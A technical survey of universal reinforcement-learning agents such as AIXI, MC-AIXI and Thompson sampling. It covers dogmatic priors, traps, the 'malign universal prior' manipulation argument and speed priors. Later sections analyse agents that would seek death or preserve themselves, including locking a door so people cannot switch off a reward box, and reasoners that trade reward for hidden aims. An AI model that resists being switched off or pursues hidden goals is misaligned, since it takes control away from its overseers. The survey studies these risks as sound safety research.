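*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with a small model class. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a prior probability of one half to the switch never happening. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

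At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth about 0.59, so the agent explores. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the switch will never happen rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so it never tries again. If the switch happens at step 150, the agent gets half the available reward from then on.

Genewein and colleagues present this tendency as natural, and Cohen and colleagues find it reasonable in a dangerous world. The agent makes the best decision given its beliefs, but if those beliefs are wrong, it may never find out.

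### AIXItl and the choice of proof system

AIXItl evaluates programs by their value under ξ, so a dogmatic prior affects it too. Under such a prior, a valid program whose next action departs from π can claim a value of at most ε/(1 + ε). AIXItl therefore follows π whenever some eligible program can justify claiming a higher value for following it.

AIXItl's limits can accidentally break this obedience. In the two-button example, suppose the eligible programs can justify only a fifth of the value of pressing left. The highest value they can justify is then 0.06 for left, but may be as high as 0.08 for right. If the value for right exceeds 0.06, AIXItl presses right and discovers that the threat was false.

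The same limits can stop AIXItl from exploring even under an ordinary prior. If pressing right is worth 0.9 but only 0.2 can be proved, AIXItl keeps pressing left for 0.3. The benefit of learning from a new action also has to be proved before it counts. AIXItl is therefore biased towards undervaluing actions with complicated consequences, and more experience does not necessarily remove this bias.

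*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a further problem that AIXI does not have, using a universal machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal system for reasoning about whole numbers, while it runs each program. If the search succeeded, the machine would make every program output a reward of 2, although the maximum is 1. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine computes exactly what an ordinary one does.

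Proving that any program's claims are valid on this machine would amount to proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AIXItl that uses Peano arithmetic as its proof system therefore has no eligible programs, whatever its limits on program length, computation time and proof length.

A stronger proof system that can prove arithmetic consistent would remove this obstacle, but a different machine could create a similar one from the stronger system's incompleteness. The earlier argument that AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits grow therefore depends on choosing a machine and a proof system that avoid such obstacles.

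The thesis's preferred design runs a limit-computable approximation of AIXI for a fixed time, which requires no proofs. It would avoid the Gödel problem, but a dogmatic prior would still mislead the agent.

### MC-AIXI and mistakes that can be undone

MC-AIXI's prior is harder to sabotage because the formula for weighting trees is fixed and every new context starts by giving 0 and 1 equal probability for each bit. The agent therefore initially treats the outcome of an untried action as random, rather than expecting the lowest possible reward forever.

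Earlier training can still produce something like dogma. If the right button failed 50 times during training, the counting rule gives it a 1 per cent chance of producing reward. An agent that carries those counts into a new setting where the button works may have no reason to press it. Leike and Hutter note that their result extends to Bayesian agents in general if the weights can be chosen freely.

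One notable exception is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can always get back to any situation. In this class, a Bayesian agent becomes asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. MC-AIXI's self-optimising theorem relies on a similar condition.

Assuming ergodicity amounts to assuming that exploration is harmless. If every mistake can be undone, a mistake only loses time, and losing a finite amount of time doesn't change the long-run average reward. An accident that takes 1,000 cycles to repair lowers the average over a million cycles by at most 0.001. The theorem's conclusion would be the same for an agent that had a thousand times as many accidents, as long as they eventually stopped.

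Cohen and colleagues object that assuming a world without irreversible mistakes differs from the usual simplifications of theory, because an algorithm designed for such a world may fail catastrophically in one that has them. By comparison, an algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another kind.

MC-AIXI's version of the ergodicity condition also concerns only the agent's percepts. If a robot permanently destroyed something outside the range of its sensors without affecting its later percepts, the environment would still count as ergodic.

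A weaker condition, recoverability, requires only that the best policy can make up for earlier mistakes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that even this is a very strong assumption if the agent's horizon doesn't grow, because recovery then has to become faster over time.

MC-AIXI plans over a fixed horizon, so a mistake that could be undone can become a trap. Suppose the agent falls into a ditch and needs 20 cycles without reward to climb out. With a horizon of 12, no plan it considers reaches the top, so it has no reason to start climbing. It stays in the ditch unless random moves get it out.

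A short horizon also brings back the problem of too little exploration. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.3. The right button does so with probability 0.8, but the agent doesn't know this. It predicts rewards from the right button with MC-AIXI's counting rule and plans exactly, without random moves.

| Horizon | Failures in a row before the agent gives up on the right button | Chance that this happens at the start |
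|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 4% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.8% |

An agent that gives up never presses the right button again, although every press would be harmless. An agent with a longer horizon has more cycles in which to benefit from what it learns, so it will tolerate more failures before giving up.

A very short horizon helps in one case. Leike and Hutter observe that AIXI with a one-step horizon predicts sequences successfully even under a dogmatic prior. When such an agent expects π's next prediction to be wrong, it expects no reward for obeying, so the threat of hell cannot deter it from disobeying. This protection depends on obeying π sometimes bringing no expected reward. If the left button always gives a reward of 0.3, a one-step agent also obeys π.

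### The AIXIjs demonstration

Aslanides tested a dogmatic prior on AIξ, the approximate agent from the wireheading demonstration. He gave it a strong but not certain belief that the squares next to its starting corner were traps. In a trap, the agent would lose 5 points per cycle forever, while waiting in the corner it would lose only 1 per cycle. The maze contained no traps, but the agent sat in the corner for the whole simulation and never earned a positive reward.

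The demonstration confirms that random sampling and a small model class do not correct a dogmatic prior. The agent's short horizon probably made it easier to deter. Under the usual settings AIξ plans six steps ahead, so, ignoring discounting, it would lose 6 points by waiting and 30 by stepping straight into a trap. If a dispenser were three moves away, the agent would stay put only if it gave the trap a probability of at least about 93 per cent. If there were no dispenser within six moves, it would lose as many points by walking as by waiting, so giving traps even a small probability would keep it in the corner.

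### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces AIXI's averaging with a random choice. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that repeats three steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the value it cares about, a period called the effective horizon.
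3. It updates its beliefs and draws again.

The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it from time to time and acting on it. Leike and colleagues prove that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment of a countable class, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no rate, so convergence may take extremely long.

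This rule overcomes the dogmatic prior. If we treat ν and ξ as the only two environments in the two-button example, the agent draws ξ about one time in eleven, presses right, and soon learns that the threat was false.

But the agent would do the same if the threat were real. While it presses left, its beliefs stay the same whether ν or ξ is true. After 50 draws, the chance that it has pressed right is over 99 per cent. If ν is true, it then gets nothing forever. It also counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from that position.

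Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, while regret measures how much less reward the agent has earned than the best policy would have earned from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average regret per step shrinks to zero, but their proof assumes that the environment is recoverable.

Computable versions of Thompson sampling may lose the guarantee. Aslanides notes that the proof needs the agent to act on each sampled environment for the full effective horizon, but he had to use the much shorter planning horizon instead. With his discount factor of 0.99, covering 99 per cent of the value takes about 460 steps, whereas his planner looked at most 15 steps ahead. In 50 runs, the agent never found the dispenser in the first 50 cycles. When it sampled an environment where the dispenser was beyond its planning horizon,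 it did nothing useful.

### Why thorough exploration finds the traps

Cohen and colleagues prove that the danger extends beyond Thompson sampling. Their main theorem concerns strong asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap in value to shrink to zero with probability 1. Leike and Hutter listed this as impossible in 2015, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves it with a bounded horizon. Inq explores more when it expects to learn more.

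The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to get almost maximal reward forever. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions a thousand times. There is a computable environment that fits all its experience so far and gives maximal reward forever after attempt 1,001. An agent that stopped trying would never become optimal in that environment, so it must go on trying without end.
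2. Repetition makes accidents certain. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

A weaker form of the theorem covers agents whose gap in value shrinks only on average over time. These agents cause the event or stop having regular opportunities to cause it.

The proof's first step requires an agent that treats every computable environment as possible. MC-AIXI's context trees cannot represent a reward that arrives on attempt 1,001, because their contexts are too short to track the number of attempts. An agent could therefore be asymptotically optimal within MC-AIXI's class without endlessly repeating long sequences of actions. It would still need to try individual actions often enough to estimate their effects, and a single action may lead into a trap.

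### Random moves in MC-AIXI

MC-AIXI's forced exploration can also lead the agent into ordinary traps, and it does not guarantee asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues note that random exploration at a declining rate does not achieve this in general environments because it can miss very rare events.

The table applies the declining exploration schedule from the 4 × 4 grid, where the agent has four actions, to a hypothetical trap. It shows the approximate chance that the agent ever enters the trap through random moves alone.

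| Moves in the exact sequence that leads to the trap | Sequence works from anywhere | Sequence works from 1% of the agent's positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | Almost 100% | 32% |
| 5 | 68% | 1% |
| 7 | 4% | 0.04% |

Random exploration is therefore dangerous mainly where a trap is only a few moves away, because under this schedule the agent makes only about 9,000 random moves in total. Kim and Lee's agents, by contrast, explore at a fixed rate forever. At a rate of 1 per cent with four actions, they randomly choose any given action about once in 400 cycles, so they will eventually fall into any trap that stays within reach.

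Random moves also don't depend on what the agent has learned. By contrast, a Thompson sampling agent or Inq would stop testing an action once it was certain of the result, although the test itself may destroy the agent.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, much as BoMAI does, but plans beyond a single episode. Under the same assumptions about its model classes, they prove the same kind of guarantee, that Mentee eventually matches its mentor and almost stops asking for help. Exploration is safe provided the mentor is, but Mentee's own choices can still be dangerous if it generalises badly.

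The approximate Mentee tested in AIXIjs used MC-AIXI's planner with a horizon of six steps and 1,200 samples. Each cell of a 10 × 10 grid contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. An agent that steps onto ten unfamiliar cells has an 11 per cent chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random.

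Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, to which it handed control in about 7 per cent of steps. It also earned more than the other three learning agents, Thompson sampling, Inq and BayesExp, which explored until they fell into traps. This is good evidence that exploration remains dangerous when planning is approximate, although the grid was full of traps and Mentee's mentor knew where they were.

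*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* uses the mechanism of the dogmatic prior to make an agent safer. The agent believes that rewards can be as low as −L, where L is large, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything unfamiliar risks a large loss for little possible gain. It lets a mentor take over when its expected value falls to −1 or below, and at random times so that it can learn.

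Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and that its own choices will not trigger any event detectable by a simple test unless a mentor has already triggered it. A dogmatic prior centred on a safe policy would offer a cruder form of the same protection, but it would stop the agent from improving on that policy while the policy earned more than ε.

The protection depends on a prior that can distinguish an unprecedented moment from everything before it. MC-AIXI's context trees cannot do this, so they could not support this proof, just as they could not support Cohen and Hutter's. The agent also needs its mentors for a long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor is in control under the theorem's schedule for about 70 per cent of steps around step one million and about 26 per cent around step one billion.

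## Whether hypotheses within the prior can manipulate the agent

A dogmatic prior misleads AIXI because of an unlucky or hostile choice of universal machine. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign" even on an ordinary machine, because some short programs simulate whole universes whose intelligent inhabitants might deliberately shape the prior's predictions. The debate has taken place mostly in blog posts. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts. Nobody has yet turned the argument into a theorem.

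### Christiano's argument

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict a camera's readings, and will base an important decision on the next prediction. The argument has six steps:

1. The prior weights programs by length and ignores running time. A short program can therefore simulate a universe with simple laws for as long as intelligent life needs to evolve.
2. Some of the resulting beings come to control much of their universe. They discover that its laws are simple, and infer that programs simulating it have a lot of weight in universal priors.
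3. Each such program must also specify which part of the simulated universe it prints, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. The beings work out which of these output channels take the fewest bits to specify, and take control of them.
4. They work out where people in other universes use a universal prior for important decisions.
5. They send those people's data through the channels, so the program that simulates them fits the camera's readings and keeps its weight.
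6. At the decisive moment they send a false prediction that serves their own ends.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives an example from our own universe. One program in the prior simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon. People could control its output by moving iron to or from the Moon.

The manipulators' program competes with an honest one that simulates the user's universe and prints what the camera records. The honest program has to single out the camera in its universe. The manipulators only have to consider places where someone is making an important decision with a prior that favours them. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If both guesses are right, ignoring everything else saves the manipulators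 30 to 40 bits.

The table shows how the competition might go, with invented numbers of bits.

| | Honest program | Manipulators, simple channel | Manipulators, complicated channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Output channel | – | 25 | 40 |
| Which data to print | 200 | 160 | 160 |
| Only one attempt in 100 such universes | – | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 500 | 492 | 507 |
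| Weight relative to the honest program | 1 | 256 | 1/128 |

A difference of 15 bits in one row decides who controls the prediction, and nobody knows how to calculate any of the rows.

Xu estimates that a universe with intelligent life might take only about 16 bytes to specify: 4 for the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world, 8 for a starting pattern and about 2 for the channel, with some rounding up. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The low figure assumes a programming language in which the Game of Life is unusually short. Such a choice can matter a lot, since a lemma in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that for any eight strings, some universal machine gives them a combined probability of at least 99 per cent.

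### Whether the manipulators' program is really shorter

One objection is that the manipulators cannot use the simplest channels, because a program that prints a cell's state from the first step will have printed a great deal before any life evolves. Xu replies that the honest program has the same problem, since it must also start reading at a particular late moment. Cole Wyeth still counts late starting times as an obstacle in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Some large numbers have short descriptions, but the manipulators need a starting time that has a short description and falls after they have evolved and prepared.

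Running many simulations adds little to the manipulators' weight in the prior. If they run a trillion copies of the user's world, a program needs about 40 bits to specify which copy it reads, so the trillion copies together weigh about as much as one copy that is easy to find.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also objects that hidden goals make a hypothesis longer. Ten extra bits would cut its prior weight by a factor of 1,024, and the added instructions might also worsen its predictions. The argument is good for the world models proposed there, which consist of variables linked by simple causal mechanisms. It is much weaker for the universal prior, because the manipulators' program contains only the laws of a universe, and the plan to deceive comes from the beings who evolve there.

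Wyeth was originally sceptical and has partly changed his mind. The universal prior doesn't assume that its data comes from a sensor attached to a predictor, so the program that describes the true environment needs extra bits to specify this. The manipulators care only about decision makers, which already narrows down much of this information, so their program doesn't have to encode that part separately. Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the manipulators' universe has to meet many conditions at once.

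### Whether the beings would try, and could succeed

Simulating other universes takes computing power that the beings could use for other things they value. Groups with different aims might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that the computing power required is roughly fixed while the number of possible targets is huge, and that rival groups could agree to share their influence. Wyeth suspects that caring about other universes in this way is a philosophical mistake, but the argument requires only one sufficiently simple universe whose inhabitants do care.

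The beings also cannot check their work, because they cannot tell from inside their universe which part of it a program prints. They have to spread their efforts over many channels, and each additional channel uses resources.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, raises what seems the most serious difficulty. Beings in a computable universe cannot compute the universal prior, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that substitute would favour fast programs and so give little weight to a program that simulates a universe for billions of years.

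A commenter answered that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will choose whom to trust without simulating the government. The commenter conceded that a predictor that used its computing power as well as possible would be safe, because no being inside one of its hypotheses could predict better with the same resources. Nostalgebraist doubts that small approximations stay small when each simulated user of the prior must also approximate the beings simulating that user, and the exchange ended without settling the question.

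### How long a deceiver can keep its weight

Manipulators that make a false prediction lose weight once the user sees what really happens. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proves a limit on repeated deception in deterministic environments. If an algorithm can recognise certain positions in the data and compute the correct bit at each from the earlier data, then the probability that a normalised universal predictor assigns to the correct bit approaches 1 at those positions. According to the paper, this result is unlikely to extend to random environments.

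The theorem doesn't set a time by which the predictions must become accurate, and a manipulator may need to succeed only once. If the honest program has 500 bits and the environment is deterministic, the predictor's total error over all time is at most 500 bits. Giving the true outcome a probability of 1 per cent adds only 6.6 bits to this total, so the bound allows about 75 errors of that size, at any moments the manipulators choose.

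AIXI is more vulnerable to manipulation than a pure predictor, because a hypothesis that predicts disaster after some action loses no weight as long as the agent avoids that action, as with a dogmatic prior. But the manipulators' program must read the agent's actions as well as output percepts, so the manipulators must also work out where in their universe those actions arrive.

### Penalising running time

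Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior in 2002 as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's. It uses a search that runs programs in phases, and in phase i each program of ℓ bits, with ℓ at most i, gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps. The longer a program takes to print the data, the later the phase in which it succeeds and the less it counts. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare Solomonoff's prior M and Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast with a variant of their own, S_Kt:

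$$M(x)=\sum_{p\to x}2^{-\ell(p)},\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Each sum covers the programs p that print the data x, and t is the number of steps p takes to print x. The formula for S_Fast is correct up to a constant factor.

Suppose a 100-bit program simulates a universe for 2^200 steps (about 10^60) before it finishes printing the data, while a 200-bit program prints the same data in 2^30 steps (about a billion).

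| Prior | Weight of the short, slow program | Weight of the longer, fast program | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's M | 2^(−100) | 2^(−200) | Slow program, by 2^100 |
| Filan and colleagues' S_Kt | 2^(−300) | 2^(−230) | Fast program, by 2^70 |
| Schmidhuber's S_Fast | 2^(−400) | 2^(−430) | Slow program, by 2^30 |

In both speed priors, doubling the running time halves a program's weight. But Schmidhuber's version counts length twice, which here gives the slow but shorter program the greater weight again. A penalty on running time therefore protects the user only if it outweighs the preference for short programs.

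Filan and colleagues prove that under S_Kt, the share of slow programs goes to zero as the data grow, provided their running time grows faster than that of some fast program. A manipulators' program might not meet this condition, because most of its running time goes on the one-off evolution of intelligent life and it might print quickly afterwards. Its handicap would then shrink by one bit each time the fast program's total running time doubled. In the example, the fast program would have to run about 10^21 times longer before the handicap disappeared, so the penalty would still work in practice.

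A speed prior also penalises the honest program that simulates the user's universe, because that program is slow. The best remaining hypotheses are quick approximate predictors, and some of these might reason about manipulators without simulating them. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a short, fast program could work out in the abstract how likely it is that aliens built a copy of Earth. A commenter there doubted that such a program could predict what the aliens would print without simulating them. Xu reports a related point from the researcher Evan Hubinger, that a fast program can search for another program to do the task. The program it finds may be slower than necessary, leaving time for reasoning that serves other ends.

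Speed priors also have weaker prediction guarantees and remain too slow to use. Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt makes only logarithmically many errors on deterministic sequences that a program can compute in polynomial time. Their method for computing S_Kt takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no polynomial-time method exists. More generally, *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that computable approximations lose the guarantee of converging on every computable environment. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the predictor considers less likely. This argument goes back to Hilary Putnam, and Sterkenburg (2026) uses a generalised form of it in *Solomonoff induction*.

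### AIXItl and rewards nobody can prove

Manipulators' programs keep their full weight in AIXItl's standard, but they can influence its action only if some candidate proves that obeying them brings reward. If no candidate can run the manipulators' universe or prove what its inhabitants will do, AIXItl ignores their promises, just as it ignores a delusion box that is too slow to simulate. Threats work no better, because a claim is the sum of proven rewards and a threat adds nothing to the claim for obeying.

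As with the delusion box, this protection weakens as AIXItl's limits grow, because a candidate might then prove what the beings will do, perhaps without simulating their whole history.

A reasoner could also be part of a candidate policy. AIXItl would follow that policy only while it had the highest proven claim of value, but these claims can be far below the true values. The reasoner could therefore give up some reward to pursue its own aims, as long as no other candidate had a higher proven claim. Candidates small enough for a computer to search through are unlikely to contain such a reasoner.

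Katayama's UCAI is more exposed to manipulation because it doesn't penalise slow programs. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post noted that a computable prior over programs that always finish, like UCAI's, could still contain universes with clever agents. Xu considers making the universal machine depend on unpredictable historical details, so that manipulators cannot know which prior to target. UCAI's random changes to its weights are too small to do this, since they only break ties.

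### From context trees to neural networks

*Learning Universal Predictors* lists both the speed prior and context tree weighting as approximations to Solomonoff induction. The speed prior makes slow universes less probable, whereas MC-AIXI's context trees cannot represent them. Predicting with a context tree only involves looking up a probability, so the tree runs no program and has no memory in which a being could plan. No hypothesis in MC-AIXI's prior therefore contains a being that could mislead it, although people who control its percepts can.

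Context trees also lack the short descriptions of complicated behaviour that Christiano's argument needs. A few lines of code can produce a complicated universe because the computer applies them again and again. In a context tree, each extra distinction usually adds two nodes, which lowers the prior weight by two bits, so a thousand more distinctions lower it by about 2,000 bits. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Christiano makes a similar point about neural networks without weight sharing, which never use the same parameters in more than one place. He thinks these are probably safe because training must set the parameters for every step of computation separately. He considers large convolutional networks, which do reuse their parameters, vulnerable if they are big enough to simulate something like the Game of Life.

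The worry about manipulation therefore applies again when models can reuse a small set of rules many times, keep information between steps and run long enough to plan. It would apply to the extensions of MC-AIXI by Yang-Zhao and colleagues only if someone supplied a question or model that already contained a reasoner with these abilities, but a large neural network might learn one.

A review posted under Xu's essay argues that an agent is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, treats hypotheses as predictions about its own percepts, and can reason well enough to work out who might be simulating it. On this view, neither the universal prior nor slow simulation is essential. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the problem depends little on Solomonoff induction. If they are right, a speed prior or a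 small model class protects an agent only while it is too weak to reason about simulators.

A capable agent might also be better at rejecting such reasoning. A commenter on Wyeth's post expects real systems to rely on something like common sense and to examine these scenarios before committing to any formal prior. This seems plausible for systems that can revise how they reason, which AIXI and UCAI cannot do.

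The objection that hidden goals take extra bits to specify also weakens as models grow. A model that predicts people well must already represent how people pursue goals, so a hypothesis with its own goals might need few additional bits.

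## Death, survival and an agent that is part of its world

Some programs in the universal prior stop producing output, so AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. AIXI needs a new percept before it can choose another action, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. On this interpretation, whether AIXI seeks or avoids death depends on whether its designers write rewards as positive or negative numbers.

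### How a change of scale makes the agent seek death

Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises value, missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Futures that don't happen add nothing to the sum of expected rewards, so death counts as 0 whatever the other rewards are, without a designer choosing that number.

Suppose an agent has ten cycles left. Staying on a path gives it a reward of 0.6 per cycle, and walking off a cliff kills it.

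| Rewards | Value of staying | Value of walking off | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 6 | 0 | Stay |
| All lowered by 1 | −4 | 0 | Walk off |
| All lowered by 1, with death as an explicit state whose reward is lowered too | −4 | −10 | Stay |

Lowering every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's behavior, because it lowers the value of every plan equally. Here it lowers the value only of plans in which the agent survives. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids an action that is certain to kill it if rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

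AIXI never considers death certain, because ξ always leaves some weight on programs that continue after any action. But the same arithmetic applies to probable death. With the lowered rewards, an action with an even chance of killing the agent at once, and which otherwise changes nothing, is worth −2, which is better than −4.

AIXI also becomes more confident of survival the longer it lives, even if the danger is real. Suppose it gives equal probability to a safe environment and one that kills it with a 10 per cent chance per cycle. After surviving 20 cycles, it gives the dangerous environment a probability of 11 per cent. Only its death could be evidence for that environment, and it cannot learn from its death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it actually takes, though it may still believe that walking off a cliff it has always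 avoided would kill it.

They suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent destroys itself as soon as it is competent enough, before it can improve itself into a superintelligence. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, since it might, for example, provoke people into destroying it.

### Death in AIXItl and MC-AIXI

Like AIXI, AIXItl has missing probability because it measures value with the unnormalised ξ. An environment program adds nothing to the reward a candidate can prove if it stops or if the candidate cannot analyse it. AIXItl therefore gives death the same value as a future whose rewards cannot be proved. If rewards are positive, it will avoid a fatal action when some candidate can prove enough reward for surviving.

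AIXItl fails with negative rewards even before death is considered. If a program runs too long, AIXItl's timer sets the program's claimed value to zero, which is a safe default when rewards are never negative. But when all rewards are negative, zero is the highest possible value, so AIXItl would take the arbitrary action of a program that had run out of time.

Changing the default to the lowest possible total would fix this, but claims would still be hard to prove because any environment program that a candidate has not examined might lower its value. To justify a claim of −2 for the dangerous action, a candidate would have to show that many programs never produce another percept, and no general method can do this. Wyeth and Hutter point out that when rewards can be negative and missing probability means death, a program generally cannot approximate values from below. The argument that AIXItl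 converges to AIXI relies on such approximation, so it does not establish that a larger AIXItl would come to seek death as AIXI does.

MC-AIXI's probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering every reward by 1 lowers the value of every 12-step plan by 12 and changes no decision. The death-seeking result therefore does not carry over to MC-AIXI. The self-preservation result does not carry over either, because MC-AIXI's planner does not account for the destruction of its own computer. MC-AIXI assigns probability 1 to its survival from the start, while the probability AIXI assigns to its own survival only approaches 1.

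Suppose work gives a reward of 0.5 per cycle, while pressing a button gives 1 but kills the agent one time in five. Over 12 cycles, always working yields 6 and always pressing yields about 3.7 on average, so an agent that knew the risk would choose to work. If the agent happened to survive ten presses, MC-AIXI's counting rule would give the next press a 95 per cent chance of reward, and a fatal press would produce no percept to correct this estimate.

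Designers can make the agent take death into account again by sending it a special percept when it "dies" in a simulated task. MC-AIXI then learns to avoid or seek that percept according to the rewards that follow it. A badly chosen reward scale can still reverse the agent's preference from survival to death. For example, if each step in a maze gives a reward of −1 and death gives 0, an agent whose horizon doesn't reach the exit will prefer to die.

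### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. In one version, the agent assumes the worst future that the reward scale allows.

In the paper's example environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time and ends the interaction the other half. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, and the weights add up to 1. The paper calculates the values for the death interpretation, and the other values follow from the definitions.

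| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest reward (here 1) | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalisation, which rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that assumes death chooses action 1, and the other two agents choose action 2. MC-AIXI would behave like the agent in the last row because its model cannot represent an interaction that ends.

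Assuming the worst also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. In the cliff example, the lowest reward falls to −1 along with the others, so walking off is worth −10 and the agent stays. Wyeth and Hutter admit that viewing missing probability as ignorance does not alone justify pessimism. Their doubts weaken the case for the tripwire, because a program that stops printing need not describe anything that would destroy a physical machine.

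### When wireheading turns into survival

Ring and Orseau study death by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs the current version of the program. They compare a survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its program is the original one and 0 otherwise, with a reward-maximising agent that has a delusion box.

The argument treats a special case with only two possible programs, the original and a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and keeps the box's reward at 0. An optimal agent running the original program sets the box to give a reward of 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original program is in place. The two agents therefore have the same utility and behave identically.

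Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent already knows its environment and still receives true information about the world alongside the altered reward. They expect that an agent that has to learn its environment would eventually behave the same way, but they do not prove it.

The most important assumption is that replacing the agent's program brings the reward down to 0, because a wireheading agent protects its program only as far as its reward depends on it. If the new program left the box giving a reward of 0.99, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 cycles would give up at most 10 units of reward to prevent the change, compared with 1,000 in Ring and Orseau's case. If the reward stayed at 1, the agent would have no reason to resist.

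MC-AIXI cannot represent its own program, but it might learn to guard a box that its rewards depend on. Suppose people sometimes come in and switch the box off, and locking the door keeps them out. The agent still receives percepts while the box is off, so its context trees can learn that an unlocked door leads to lower rewards. It cannot learn the same about people who switch off the agent itself, because it receives no percepts while it is off. Its short horizon also leaves it open to slow interventions, because an agent that plans 12 cycles ahead will not act against a threat that it could stop only 20 cycles in advance.

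AIXItl might be more protective than AIXI. Suppose leaving the door open preserves 99 per cent of the future reward on average, but proving this requires predicting what people will do, and candidate programs can prove only half of it. Locking the door loses 5 per cent of the reward but makes the rest easy to prove. AIXI would leave the door open, but AIXItl would lock it because it gives no credit for unproved rewards. Nobody has demonstrated this behavior; it is inferred from how AIXItl is defined.

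### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, begins with Alexei, who plays a video game that he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. AIXI is similarly separate from its environment, because each environment program receives the agent's actions from outside. AIXI might predict exactly where a falling anvil will land and still assume that its next action will reach the environment as usual, even if the anvil crushes the computer that runs AIXI.

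This does not prove that AIXI would destroy itself. Designers could add sensors that lower the reward when damage is likely, and AIXI could learn to avoid danger without knowing what the signal means. MC-AIXI could learn this too if the signal came within its context and horizon.

AIXI might also learn from harmless tampering that physical events can take away its control. For example, engineers could briefly disturb its computer so that its robot arm moves differently from what it chose. AIXI might then expect that crushing the computer would end its control permanently and leave it little reward. To learn this, the agent must compare the movement with the action it would have chosen. If it instead reads its past actions from a log that the tampering has also changed, the log will match the movement and the agent will see no sign that it lost control.

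MC-AIXI could learn that heat makes its arm unreliable if the intended action, the heat and the movement all fit in its context. It would have more trouble predicting that an anvil has the same effect, because its trees treat the two situations as separate contexts unless they share the relevant bits.

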